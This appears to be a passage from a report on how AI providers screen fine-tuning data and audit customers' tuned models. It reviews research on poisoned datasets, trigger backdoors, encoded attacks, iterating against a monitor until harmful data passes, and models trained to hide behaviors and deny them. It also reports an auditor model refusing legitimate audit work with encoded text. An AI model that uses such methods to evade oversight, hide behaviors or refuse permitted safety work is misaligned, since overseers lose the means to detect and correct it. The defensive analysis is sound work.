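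OpenAI and Microsoft both offer fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so models tuned from the same base can undergo different tests depending on which provider the customer uses. Eight of OpenAI's 13 categories fall roughly within Microsoft's four. Illegal acts, propaganda, policy-violating advice and sensitive data have no obvious counterpart on Microsoft's list. For example, a model trained to help with fraud might fail OpenAI's test for illegal acts but pass all four of Microsoft's tests, unless Microsoft has since added categories.

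OpenAI's and Microsoft's filters also give different results on training data. Cohen (2024) reported in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that Microsoft rejected a dataset for violence, then rejected it again after Cohen had cleaned it with OpenAI's moderation tool at a very strict threshold. Honest customers therefore can't use one company's filter to predict whether another's will accept their data.

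### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AI models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock's one documented check on fine-tuning jobs appears in AWS's list of error messages, *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. Automated tests can flag a job for including material that may be inconsistent with Anthropic's license terms. AWS advises the customer to make sure the training data complies with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists. The message doesn't include a category or a line in the file, so it helps both honest and malicious customers less than Microsoft's message does.

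This check seems to apply to very few models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which was released in 2024. The others it lists are Amazon's Nova and Titan models and seven versions of Meta's Llama. AWS doesn't document an equivalent check for them in its list of errors. For the first version of Nova, AWS's *Responsible use* describes safety as a responsibility that AWS shares with its customers and tells customers to evaluate outputs for their own purposes.

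Bedrock also offers reinforcement fine-tuning for three models, none of them Anthropic's. Customers can write their own code to score the model's answers, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. A provider that screened only the prompts for such a job would miss the code that determines which answers the training rewards.

When Anthropic introduced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, it wrote in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that its fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. A training method that protects refusals would be valuable, particularly against accidental damage. But a claim about the method can't replace testing each customer's model, because the training data differs from job to job.

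### Google and the open-weight hosts

Google offers an optional evaluation at the end of a tuning job, and the customer decides what it measures. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* measures fluency. Other options compare the model's answers with reference texts. A customer could add a safety metric at their own expense, but a malicious customer wouldn't. In the sample code, a finished job returns an address for the model and one for each saved checkpoint, and a customer using Google's web console can go straight from the finished job to a page for trying out the model. Google Cloud's general overview of tuning discusses evaluation only in terms of quality. Google may still screen jobs without telling customers in advance, but these guides give customers no reason to expect it.

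Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets rules for customers but describes no test of the data or the model, though separate service terms also apply to Tinker, the company's fine-tuning API. The policy prohibits many uses, including weapons with mass-casualty potential, malicious code and fraud. Customers are responsible for their own compliance and that of anyone they let use the model. If they offer the model to the public, they must also disclose any serious risks they know about.

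The policy also forbids customers to disable or remove a model's safeguards in order to produce prohibited content. A customer who accidentally weakens refusals while training a model on legal documents probably hasn't broken this rule, because they didn't do it for that purpose. The resulting model could still be unsafe, and without a test, both Thinking Machines and the customer may miss the problem, in which case the rule about disclosing known risks doesn't help.

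Together AI and Fireworks AI also host open-weight models and restrict harmful content in their terms of service, according to ConductAtlas, a company that tracks such terms. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy* classes Fireworks' clause on prohibited content as a common type, found on 286 of 352 platforms. In its record on Together, ConductAtlas describes restrictions that Together enforces through its "platform controls", which could mean many things. Neither record is evidence for or against checks on fine-tuning jobs. A clause like this gives a provider grounds to act against a customer once it discovers a problem, but the provider still needs a way to discover it.

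### What the documented tests can detect

A model trained on openly harmful answers will answer openly harmful questions, so the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe should catch it if the subject is on the company's list. The tests can also catch an honest customer's model that has lost many of its refusals by accident. Such customers may well outnumber malicious ones, which is a good reason to run a simple test on every job.

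Standard questions don't reveal hidden behavior, because they contain neither the trigger nor the code that would bring it out. Neither company describes choosing test questions based on the customer's training data, although both have that data when they run the test.

The lists leave out some harmful behavior that isn't hidden behind a trigger. OpenAI has no category for insecure code or for hostility toward humans, the two main harmful behaviors of the models that Betley and colleagues trained. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code through OpenAI's API and then questioned the finished models, so OpenAI's checks must have let those models through unless it made an exception for the researchers.

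The documented tests also seem to judge each model by a fixed standard instead of comparing it with its base model. Suppose a base model never gives harmful answers in some category, but does so 3% of the time after fine-tuning. If the threshold is 5%, the fine-tuned model passes. Comparing the two models would reveal the change, and the provider could then look for the cause in the training data.

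### What nobody publishes

None of these companies publishes its thresholds, its test questions, the number of questions or its error rates. Without them, a customer or regulator can't work out what a pass means. An invented rule shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose that a provider blocks a model if more than 5% of its answers in a category are harmful, and that each answer has the same independent chance of being harmful. The table gives the probability of a block in that category:

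| Underlying rate of harmful answers | With 20 questions | With 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 5% | 26% | 38% |
| 10% | 61% | 94% |

With only 20 questions, a model at twice the permitted rate would pass about four times in ten. Testing more categories also makes it more likely that an acceptable model fails. A model with a 2% rate in each of 13 categories, well within the limit, would have about an 18% chance of failing at least one of the 100-question tests.

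Asking more questions makes the measurement more precise but doesn't help detect triggers. The model in which Qi and colleagues planted a trigger had a rate of 4.2% without the trigger. Under the invented rule, a 100-question test without the trigger would block this model about 24% of the time. A 1,000-question test would block it only about 9% of the time, because the measured rate would usually be closer to 4.2%, which is below the limit.

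Providers have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a customer who knew them could train a model to refuse exactly those requests. They also have some reason to hide the thresholds, because a customer could aim for a score just below them. These reasons apply much less to error rates. A provider could report what share of known harmful fine-tunes its checks caught, and what share of benign ones they wrongly stopped, without revealing the questions.

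## Can harmful training data be caught before training?

A provider that rejects a harmful dataset avoids creating a harmful model and saves the cost of training and testing it. Openly harmful files are fairly easy to reject, but the difficult ones may contain no line that a reviewer would object to. To catch those, a provider has to look for patterns across the whole file or estimate what the file would do to a model.

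| Method | What the provider needs | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on single examples | Rules about prohibited or suspicious content | One model call per line | Harm that no single line reveals |
| Language model that reads the file | A capable model with search tools, ideally with records of past jobs | Dozens of model calls per file | Rare lines in large files, and subtle patterns |
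| Statistical test | A feature to measure and its normal rate | Very little once someone has chosen the feature | Features that nobody thought to measure |
| Scoring examples by their effect on the model | The base model's weights and samples of the feared behavior | Roughly one training pass over the file | Effects that depend on a combination of examples |

### Classifiers that judge one example at a time

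A classifier checks one example at a time for rule violations, so the provider must then decide from thousands of results whether to accept the file. OpenAI's documentation in early 2025, as Davies and colleagues quote it, said the company could reject a dataset that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies." Some tolerance is reasonable, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples will flag about 100 in a harmless file of 10,000.

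However, a percentage tolerance allows more flagged lines as the file grows. A 1% tolerance allows 1,000 flagged lines in a 100,000-line file, and Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. The provider could instead have a more capable model recheck every flagged line, which costs little if the classifier flags few lines.

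Classifiers can screen for unusual data as well as harmful data. Davies and colleagues prompted o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to act as two monitors. One looked for violations of OpenAI's rules, and the other looked for unusual exchanges that might be attempts to bypass a safeguard. The team ran both on conversations with fine-tuned models and expected similar results on training data, which usually resembles those conversations. Against two encoded attacks, the rules monitor flagged only 13% to 33% of exchanges. With the second monitor added, the system blocked 66% to 77%. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, could decode the text and recognize it as harmful. A provider that has a capable model read its customers' data is therefore well placed to catch encoded attacks.

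### Why better classifiers aren't enough

Some attacks would defeat any classifier that judges examples separately. Davies and colleagues call an attack *pointwise undetectable* if every example in it follows the provider's rules and contains a reply that the original model might well have given. The harm comes only from the combination of examples. An honest customer could have sent any one of them, so a classifier can't flag them without also flagging honest customers' data.

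If no example is more than k times as common in the attacker's file as in honest files, then any classifier that wrongly flags a share ε of honest examples can flag at most kε of the attacker's. With k = 1.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags at most 1.1% of the attacker's examples, so the provider can hardly tell the attacker's file from an honest one.

Davies and colleagues built two attacks of this kind, and the training files for both passed OpenAI's screening. With either attack, the fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of a set of prohibited multiple-choice questions. Adding both of the team's monitors reduced the share of correct, unblocked answers by less than two percentage points for one attack and by 13 to 16 points for the other. The team attributes the larger drop to mistakes by the monitors.

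The argument depends on a provider allowing harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate or classify it. A provider could ban such text from training files, but that would shut out customers who build moderation tools, and it wouldn't solve the problem. After the team trained GPT-4o on files with no harmful text, the model still answered 69% to 98% of the prohibited questions correctly when no monitor was running.

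These experiments used only multiple-choice questions, and Davies and colleagues don't consider the attack the most practical one available. The experiments show a limit on what sample-by-sample screening can guarantee, but they don't show that customers are likely to attack this way. The published version, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, recommends in its abstract that researchers focus on "multi-point defences," which consider several examples together.

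Anthropic found a more ordinary weakness when it tested a screen similar to its own. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production. They let Claude practice against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and roleplay. According to Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, the monitor judged each row separately and accepted datasets with only a few flagged rows.

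A better monitor might catch these datasets, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using them to improve future monitors. Practicing against a copy of the monitor was probably important too. If each new dataset had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Customers don't normally have a copy of the provider's monitor, but free and detailed rejections like Microsoft's let them practice in a similar way. Limiting the number of rejected uploads per account would therefore help even if the monitor stayed the same.

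### Language models that read the whole file

A language model that reads many examples together can detect, for instance, that all the business advice in a file flatters the user. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses such readings to predict whether training on a dataset will make a model misbehave. GPT-5 searches a dataset of 1,000 examples, reads roughly 100 to 200 of them, and writes a short report on any patterns that could cause misbehavior. In a second reading, the system scores how coherently the data pushes a model toward each of 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattery.

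A simple formula then gives the probability p that training will cause a particular failure:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁γ + w₂B + w₃α + w₄b

γ is the dataset's score for that failure, and B is its highest score for any failure. The other two inputs are α, how often the failure appeared after earlier training jobs, and b, how often the base model already shows it. The weights w come from jobs whose outcomes are known. B has by far the most influence, because a dataset that pushes the model strongly toward one failure tends to cause several kinds of misbehavior.

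Chen and colleagues' system achieved an AUROC of 0.801 on new datasets and five models more capable than any they had used to set the weights. When they gave 17 leading models 100 raw examples and asked for a prediction directly, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Every example in the datasets built to cause failures had passed a safety monitor, so reading the whole file added information beyond the individual checks. The formula contributed less to the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when the team put the four inputs in its prompt, although its probabilities were less accurate.

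The system needs records of past jobs, which a large provider already has. The team averages five readings for each score, so covering all 16 failures takes 80 readings of a short report in addition to the original search. That is practical for most jobs, though perhaps not for one as small as OpenAI's 15-minute example.

Larger files are harder to screen because a model that reads only 200 examples could easily miss a few poisoned lines among 100,000. Chen and colleagues did not test larger datasets or deliberately disguised ones. They also measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, which may not predict how a model behaves in conversation.

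Screening works much less well on some subtle poisoning. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied poisoned data that taught AI agents to rely on a tool under an attacker's control. The attack worked at most 0.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, but ordinary reinforcement learning raised that to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training. Standard safety classifiers didn't flag the mechanism. When language models acted as auditors, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct, even after repeated improvements to the prompt. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent also missed most harmful fine-tuning jobs when it could read only the training data.

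### Deleting the suspicious lines

A provider that finds suspicious examples could delete them and train on the rest. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. They gave a classifier their system's predictions and had it remove the lines it judged harmful. Across four models, training on the remaining data caused the least misbehavior on multiple-choice tests of the four options compared, with one tie. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misbehavior rose by 0.09 with this filtering and 0.13 with no filtering, but the error bars overlapped.

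*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering often works surprisingly poorly on a developer's own data too. Their Google DeepMind team studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the replies removed these traits, but deleting the prompts from the training data didn't. One possible explanation is that the remaining examples contain very mild versions of the trait. Another is subliminal learning.

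A provider that finds a suspicious line in the training data would therefore do better to investigate the whole job than to delete the line. Deleting it could leave the behavior in place and remove the best clue about what to test in the finished model.

### Statistical tests on the dataset

A statistical test can detect a pattern too weak for any reader to notice. Suppose that some feature, such as a particular way of opening a reply, appears in 50% of normal examples and 55% of a customer's. Seeing the feature in one example makes it only 1.1 times as likely that the example came from this customer, which is almost no evidence. Across n examples, the number of standard errors between the customer's rate p and the normal rate p₀ is

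z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of 5 points gives z ≈ 3.2. An honest file would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about once in 640 tries. With 10,000 examples at the same rates, z would be 10. A test on the whole file avoids the limit that Davies and colleagues describe because it can combine 1,000 examples, each worthless as evidence on its own, into strong evidence.

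However, the provider must know which feature to measure. It can partly address this by measuring many features, because the number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of features. To test 1,000 independent features with a 1% chance of any false alarm, it would have to raise the threshold to about 4.4 standard errors, and would then need about 2,000 examples for an even chance of catching the 55% feature. For a million features, it would need about 3,300. But the list still has to include the right feature, and an attacker can choose one that isn't on it, such as a relationship between the question and the wording of the answer.

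Choosing a normal rate to compare against is also difficult, because honest customers differ from one another. If their true rates for some feature typically vary by 5 percentage points around 50%, a customer at 55% is unremarkable, however many examples the provider checks. A provider could get a better comparison by having the base model answer the customer's own prompts. This requires generating one reply per prompt, and an honest customer's replies will still differ from the base model's, since customers fine-tune a model to change how it answers.

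Patterns are also harder to find when they occupy only part of a file. In an extreme case, *keshavs's Shortform*, a brief update on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports that changing which model wrote only 100 of the fine-tuning completions (0.5%) can be enough for an attacker to covertly tamper with the resulting model. These figures imply a dataset of about 20,000 examples.

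Whether a count would reveal 100 altered lines depends on how common their shared feature is elsewhere. Suppose that all 100 have it:

| Normal rate of the feature | Expected in 20,000 normal lines | Expected with 100 altered lines | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,050 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 20 | about 120 | about 22 |

Counting is a good way to look for unusual triggers, since a rare word would stand out immediately, but it is a poor way to look for a change of author, because a common habit of style would not stand out.

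In a short experiment, Davies and colleagues found that an attacker can also spread a pattern over more features, making each one weaker, with little loss of accuracy. They call for more research on tests that use many examples, but some later work is discouraging for defenders. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* describes an attack that adapts subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data. It reports that the attack works across model families and beats "unrealistically strong dataset-level defences." Ordinary subliminal learning is limited by its need for a shared starting model, but that limit evidently doesn't protect a provider from this variant.

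### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Another approach avoids choosing a textual feature and asks what each example would do to the model. During training, the model's *loss* on a reply measures how unlikely the model finds that reply. The *gradient* describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. If training takes a small step of size η on example i, the loss on some harmful reply h changes by approximately

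ΔLₕ ≈ −η gᵢ · gₕ

where gᵢ and gₕ are the gradients for the example and the harmful reply. A large positive product gᵢ · gₕ means that the example makes the harmful reply more likely, even if the two have no words in common. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this idea to emergent misalignment by comparing the gradients of insecure code examples with those of harmful replies from the misaligned models.

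The provider needs the base model's weights, which it has, and some harmful replies to compare with. Computing the gradients once takes about as much compute as one training pass over the data, so it would add about a tenth to the compute for OpenAI's sample job, which made 10 passes. The provider still has to know what type of behavior to look for when it chooses the harmful replies, but it doesn't have to know how the data conveys that behavior.

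*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) made progress on that problem. Its method, GradDiff, compared the poisoned and clean datasets from the phantom transfer research and identified the planted trait without advance knowledge of what it was. However, a provider usually has only the customer's file, with no clean dataset to compare it to. The base model's replies to the same prompts might serve as a substitute, but they would also differ from an honest customer's data in many harmless ways.

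A provider can also use *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Chen and colleagues describe another team's method, which averages the activations produced by the candidate data and inserts the result into the base model to predict how training would change the model's behavior. This requires access to the model's internals, so the company hosting a proprietary model could do it but an outside auditor couldn't.

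All scores for individual examples share the weakness that an example's effect can change as the model trains on the others. The gradient formula describes only one small step from the base model. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples, for instance, needed clean ones to take effect. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), the team's summary of that work, identifies this dependence on other examples as a possible limitation of any method that audits or filters training data in isolation.

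### Adding safety examples

When a provider can't tell whether a customer's training file is safe, it can add examples of good behavior, such as polite refusals of harmful requests, and train on the combined data. This costs little and doesn't require the provider to find the harmful examples. It makes the most sense against accidental damage to the model's safety, although in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments it undid only part of that damage.

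Later evidence is mixed. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, later training on good data largely reversed emergent misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues found that adding good data to the bad mainly hid the misalignment. The good data in these experiments included general good behavior as well as refusals, so it's unclear how much a provider would gain from training on refusals alone.

Safety examples are a weak defense against a trigger. The refusals in Souly and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning sets didn't contain the trigger, so they were consistent with the hidden behavior and didn't prevent it. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that if a provider wrote safety examples that closely resembled the customer's task, those examples might add the contrast that a weak poison needs to become a working trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this on a commercial service.

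Repeated safety training also makes later tests harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues warn that it can make a model overfit to the tests that exposed a problem, and may even teach the model to hide its misalignment. A provider can guard against this by training on the customer's complete file and testing the model before adding any safety examples, then running safety training as a second stage and testing again to see what changed. The second stage takes extra time, but with a LoRA adapter, storing both versions takes little space.

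Honest customers may also object to the change. Extra refusals could make a medical or security product less useful, and customers paying for a particular behavior would reasonably want to know that the provider has added its own training data.

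## How well can an AI auditor test the finished model?

Training data can suggest what a model has learned, but a provider has to question the model to find out what it does. Choosing the questions is difficult because standard ones rarely bring out hidden behavior. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that runs attack-specific tests on its own. It looks for clues in the customer's training file, tests them on both the fine-tuned model and the base model, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

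### The agent and its tools

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with no extra training. Its instructions describe a general safety audit and don't mention particular attacks, because Egler and colleagues wanted it to cope with new ones. It can use its tools in any order and as often as it likes:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Dataset viewer | Shows one line of the training file at a time |
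| Summarizer | Has a cheaper model read the whole file in chunks of 100 examples and copy out suspicious lines, then condenses the results |
| Model questioning | Sends the same prompt to both models and returns both answers |
| Python | Runs code, mostly to encode requests and decode replies |
| Standard benchmark | Sends a model Qi and colleagues' list of 330 harmful requests and returns every answer, with the share that were harmful |
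| Adapted benchmark | Sends the same list under conditions the agent chooses, such as an instruction or trigger from the training file |

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful models and five benign ones, and audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The harmful models cover most of the known ways to hide harmful behavior. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful models' training files. It flagged lines in two files built from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary conversations, but it also flags about 11% of HelpSteer itself. One of those two files contained 10 attack examples among 990 normal ones, and the tool flagged none of the 10.

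### One audit of an encoded attack

In one published audit, the customer's training file taught the model to read and write scrambled text. The auditing agent viewed a few lines of the file and worked out the code. It then wrote a harmful request in that code, added an instruction from the file, and sent the prompt to both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The base model replied that it couldn't decode the message without a key, while the fine-tuned model gave detailed harmful instructions.

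The agent also ran the whole benchmark with the requests encoded, and the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 49% of them. The same model still refused harmful requests in plain English. The agent gave the fine-tuning job a score of 9. It needed the training data to write the test and the fine-tuned model to run it.

Egler and colleagues published an excerpt from one audit of each model. These excerpts are illustrations and not averages, but they show how much the choice of test matters:

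| Model's training data | Harmful answers, standard benchmark | Harmful answers, adapted benchmark | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful models* | | | |
| 10 examples stressing obedience | 10% | 84% | 9 |
| 1,000 examples under another odd instruction | 0.7% | 31% | 9 |
| 10 obedience examples among 990 normal ones | 2.3% | 51% | 9 |
| Encoded attack, scrambled text | Not given | 49% | 9 |
| Encoded attack, text resembling verse | 14% | 35% | 9 |
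| Insecure code behind a trigger | 6.3% | 40% | 9 |
| Insecure code | 11% | Not given | 8 |
| Number lists from a misaligned model | 4.3% | Not given | 6 |
| *Benign models* | | | |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 7.3% | Not given | 2 |
| Ordinary conversations (HelpSteer) | 2.3% | Not given | 3 |
| Proteins and diseases | 7.3% | Not given | 6 |
| Kashmiri | 7% | Not given | 4 |
| Insecure code for teaching | 1.7% | Not given | 6 |

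On the standard benchmark, four of the seven harmful models with a published figure had lower rates of harmful answers than the Alpaca and protein models, so no threshold would separate the two groups. This is partly because the benchmark also counts milder answers, such as investment tips and political messages, as harmful. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 5.3% before fine-tuning on Alpaca. The two-point rise afterward is only about one standard error on 330 requests, so it could easily be chance.

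### Results by tool

The table gives the AUROC for each set of tools and the share of harmful audits detected at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Model questioning only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset viewer only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Viewer and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
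| Viewer, questioning, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Viewer, questioning, summarizer | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Viewer, questioning, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Viewer, questioning, adapted benchmark, summarizer | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

When the agent questioned the models without seeing the training data, it did barely better than guessing. It could ask anything, but it had no reason to try the right instruction, trigger or code. With the data, it had something specific to test, and it could then use the adapted benchmark to measure the result on hundreds of requests instead of a few.

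Giving the agent more tools raised the scores of harmful models, but also of some benign ones, because an agent with more ways to attack a model is more likely to find one that works. In one audit of the Alpaca model, the agent sent a request in a simple, widely known code. The base model decoded it and refused, while the fine-tuned model answered with a generic list. This was a real weakness, but nothing in the Alpaca data had taught the model that code. A provider could reduce such false alarms by giving more weight to failures under conditions that the training file suggests and treating other failures as accidental damage.

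This probably explains why the full set of tools had a lower AUROC (0.811) than the set with only the viewer, questioning and the adapted benchmark (0.865). When the fully equipped agent missed an attack, it gave the harmful model a middling score, and it gave some benign models middling scores too. The difference in AUROC may also be partly chance. It is about 1.6 standard errors by a standard approximation that treats all the audits as independent, although they cover only 13 models.

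The 56.2% figure is even more fragile, because it depends on tolerating one high-scoring benign audit. Without Python, the detection rate was 4.2% at 1% false positives, but at 5% it was almost the same as with Python. Python is therefore unlikely to be the reason the auditor caught half the harmful models. More likely, a few benign audits happened to score highest in the run without it. A provider choosing from this table could reasonably prefer the smaller set, which detected 45.3% of harmful audits with no false positives.

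The 56.2% figure also uses a threshold of 9, so it doesn't count models that the agent scored 7 or 8, which its scoring guide defines as high risk. The guide reserves 9 and 10 for "severe and systematic safety failures." In the published audit of the insecure code model, the agent found flaws in nearly all of the security-sensitive code and scored the model 8, so a provider using the threshold of 9 would have deployed it.

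### Which attacks it caught

With all tools and a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected each attack at least some of the time and could often explain it. For the models trained under an odd instruction, the agent described what the instruction was for and confirmed this by giving the instruction to the fine-tuned model.

The model with a trigger received some of the highest average scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included descriptions of such models. The agent may therefore do worse on triggers that don't resemble the published examples. Egler and colleagues also expect it to miss some triggers that depend on meaning instead of a fixed string.

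The 10 obedience examples among 990 normal ones were hard to find with the viewer alone. A typical audit lasted about 20 turns, and the viewer shows one line per turn. An agent that spent all 20 turns reading random lines would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 10. The summarizer solved this by covering the whole file.

Of the two encoded attacks, the one resembling verse was harder to detect because the agent had more trouble writing and decoding it. Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate. When the agent did flag the model trained this way, its reason was often doubtful. It suspected that the prompts asking only for numbers were a way around the model's refusals. In the published audit, this model gave slightly fewer harmful answers than its base model.

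A customer could also add text to the training file to mislead the auditor, such as a claim that the data is harmless and an instruction to ignore signs to the contrary. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed. A provider should at least have the agent treat everything in the file as evidence and never as instructions.

### Ten audits and an eleventh

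Audits of the same model can produce quite different scores because an agent may fixate on a few examples. Egler and colleagues therefore ran 10 audits of each model and gave the results to an eleventh agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further. With only the dataset viewer and model questioning, the combined audit detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. At a 1% false positive rate, the combined audit detected 50.7%.

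Pooling runs also helped in an earlier Anthropic exercise, in which agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and pooling many runs raised this to 42%.

The improvement comes mostly from removing stray high scores for benign models, and repeating audits can add only so much more. Suppose each audit independently flags 40% of harmful models and 5% of benign ones, roughly the single agent's rates. A rule requiring at least three flags out of 10 would then catch 83% of harmful models and wrongly flag 1.2% of benign ones. The eleventh agent did much worse than that, which suggests that repeated audits tend to miss the same models. Repeating the audit on a file of numbers won't help if no audit finds anything to test.

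A single audit with the viewer and questioning took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 average price of the fine-tuning jobs in the study. Eleven audits would cost at least $11, or about 9% of that price. The benchmarks and the summarizer add to the cost, and Egler and colleagues don't give a price for the full set.

For small jobs, though, an audit can cost more than the fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20, and even the cheapest audit would have cost five times as much. A provider that wants to audit every job would have to absorb the cost or set a minimum price per job.

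### The choice of auditor

Egler and colleagues also tested two other models as the auditor, using the viewer and questioning. In audits of harmful models, OpenAI's o3 detected the harm 16.6% of the time at a 1% false positive rate, close to Claude's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, correctly gave benign models low scores but couldn't elicit the harmful behavior. Claude was the best at eliciting it but also the most likely to give benign models high scores.

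A more capable model isn't always a better auditor. The team used Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with encoded text or with material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A provider that audits with its own strongest model would need a version allowed to handle such material.

All these figures date from October 2025, before the stronger auditors of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the test with a 2026 model. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) comes closest, but it covers only reading the training data. It reports that recent leading models reliably flagged the data from two of Egler and colleagues' attacks, but nearly all missed a newer attack. Today's agents would probably beat 56.2% on the original eight attacks, but it is much less certain how they would do against customers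 who design attacks to evade them.

### AuditBench: finding a behavior without the data

Egler and colleagues' agent could use the training file. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent can find without one. They trained copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations, or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, they trained one version on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and another on 40,000 documents describing it. They then applied two kinds of training against confessing to separate copies of each version, for a total of 56 models.

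Training models not to confess made them much less likely to admit their behavior. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, models taught with documents at first admitted their behavior on about 51% of test prompts, and those taught with conversations on about 9%. After the stronger training, which penalized confessions directly, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. A provider therefore can't rely on asking a model what is wrong with it, at least if somebody has trained it not to confess.

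The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made 10 guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The investigator did well on behaviors that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, and badly on those that appear only in particular contexts.

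The most useful additional tools took the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Having it continue raw text with no chat format raised the success rate to 58.0%, and having it write the user's side of the conversation gave a rate of 53.2%. For example, one model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. When asked to write user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

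Most of the gain came from models taught with documents, though. A fine-tuning customer usually uploads example conversations. For models taught that way and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models are probably the closer comparison for a provider whose customer has trained a model to hide something.

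### Tools that work alone and fail with an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator agent by checking whether its output contained good evidence of the hidden behavior. Several tools that did well on this check gave the agent little help. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Some of the failures came from agents not using the tools they had. The tool for continuing raw text raised the success rate to 58.0%, but only when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and the tool returned all the results at once. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs, and its success rate was no better than with ordinary chat.

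Other tools made the investigator less successful. Petri, an open-source auditing agent from Anthropic, supplied summaries of 50 conversations it had already held with the model. Investigators that read them asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as those that didn't. In half of these runs, the investigator used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the 14 behaviors. Overall success fell to 30.9%, although Petri did help with a few behaviors, including deference to users who are wrong. Success was even lower, at 22.3%, with a method that alters the model's internal computation to make it more honest, because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

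Good evidence doesn't help if the investigator misreads it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for ordinary flattery. Thinking of the right explanation is much harder than recognizing it once someone suggests it.

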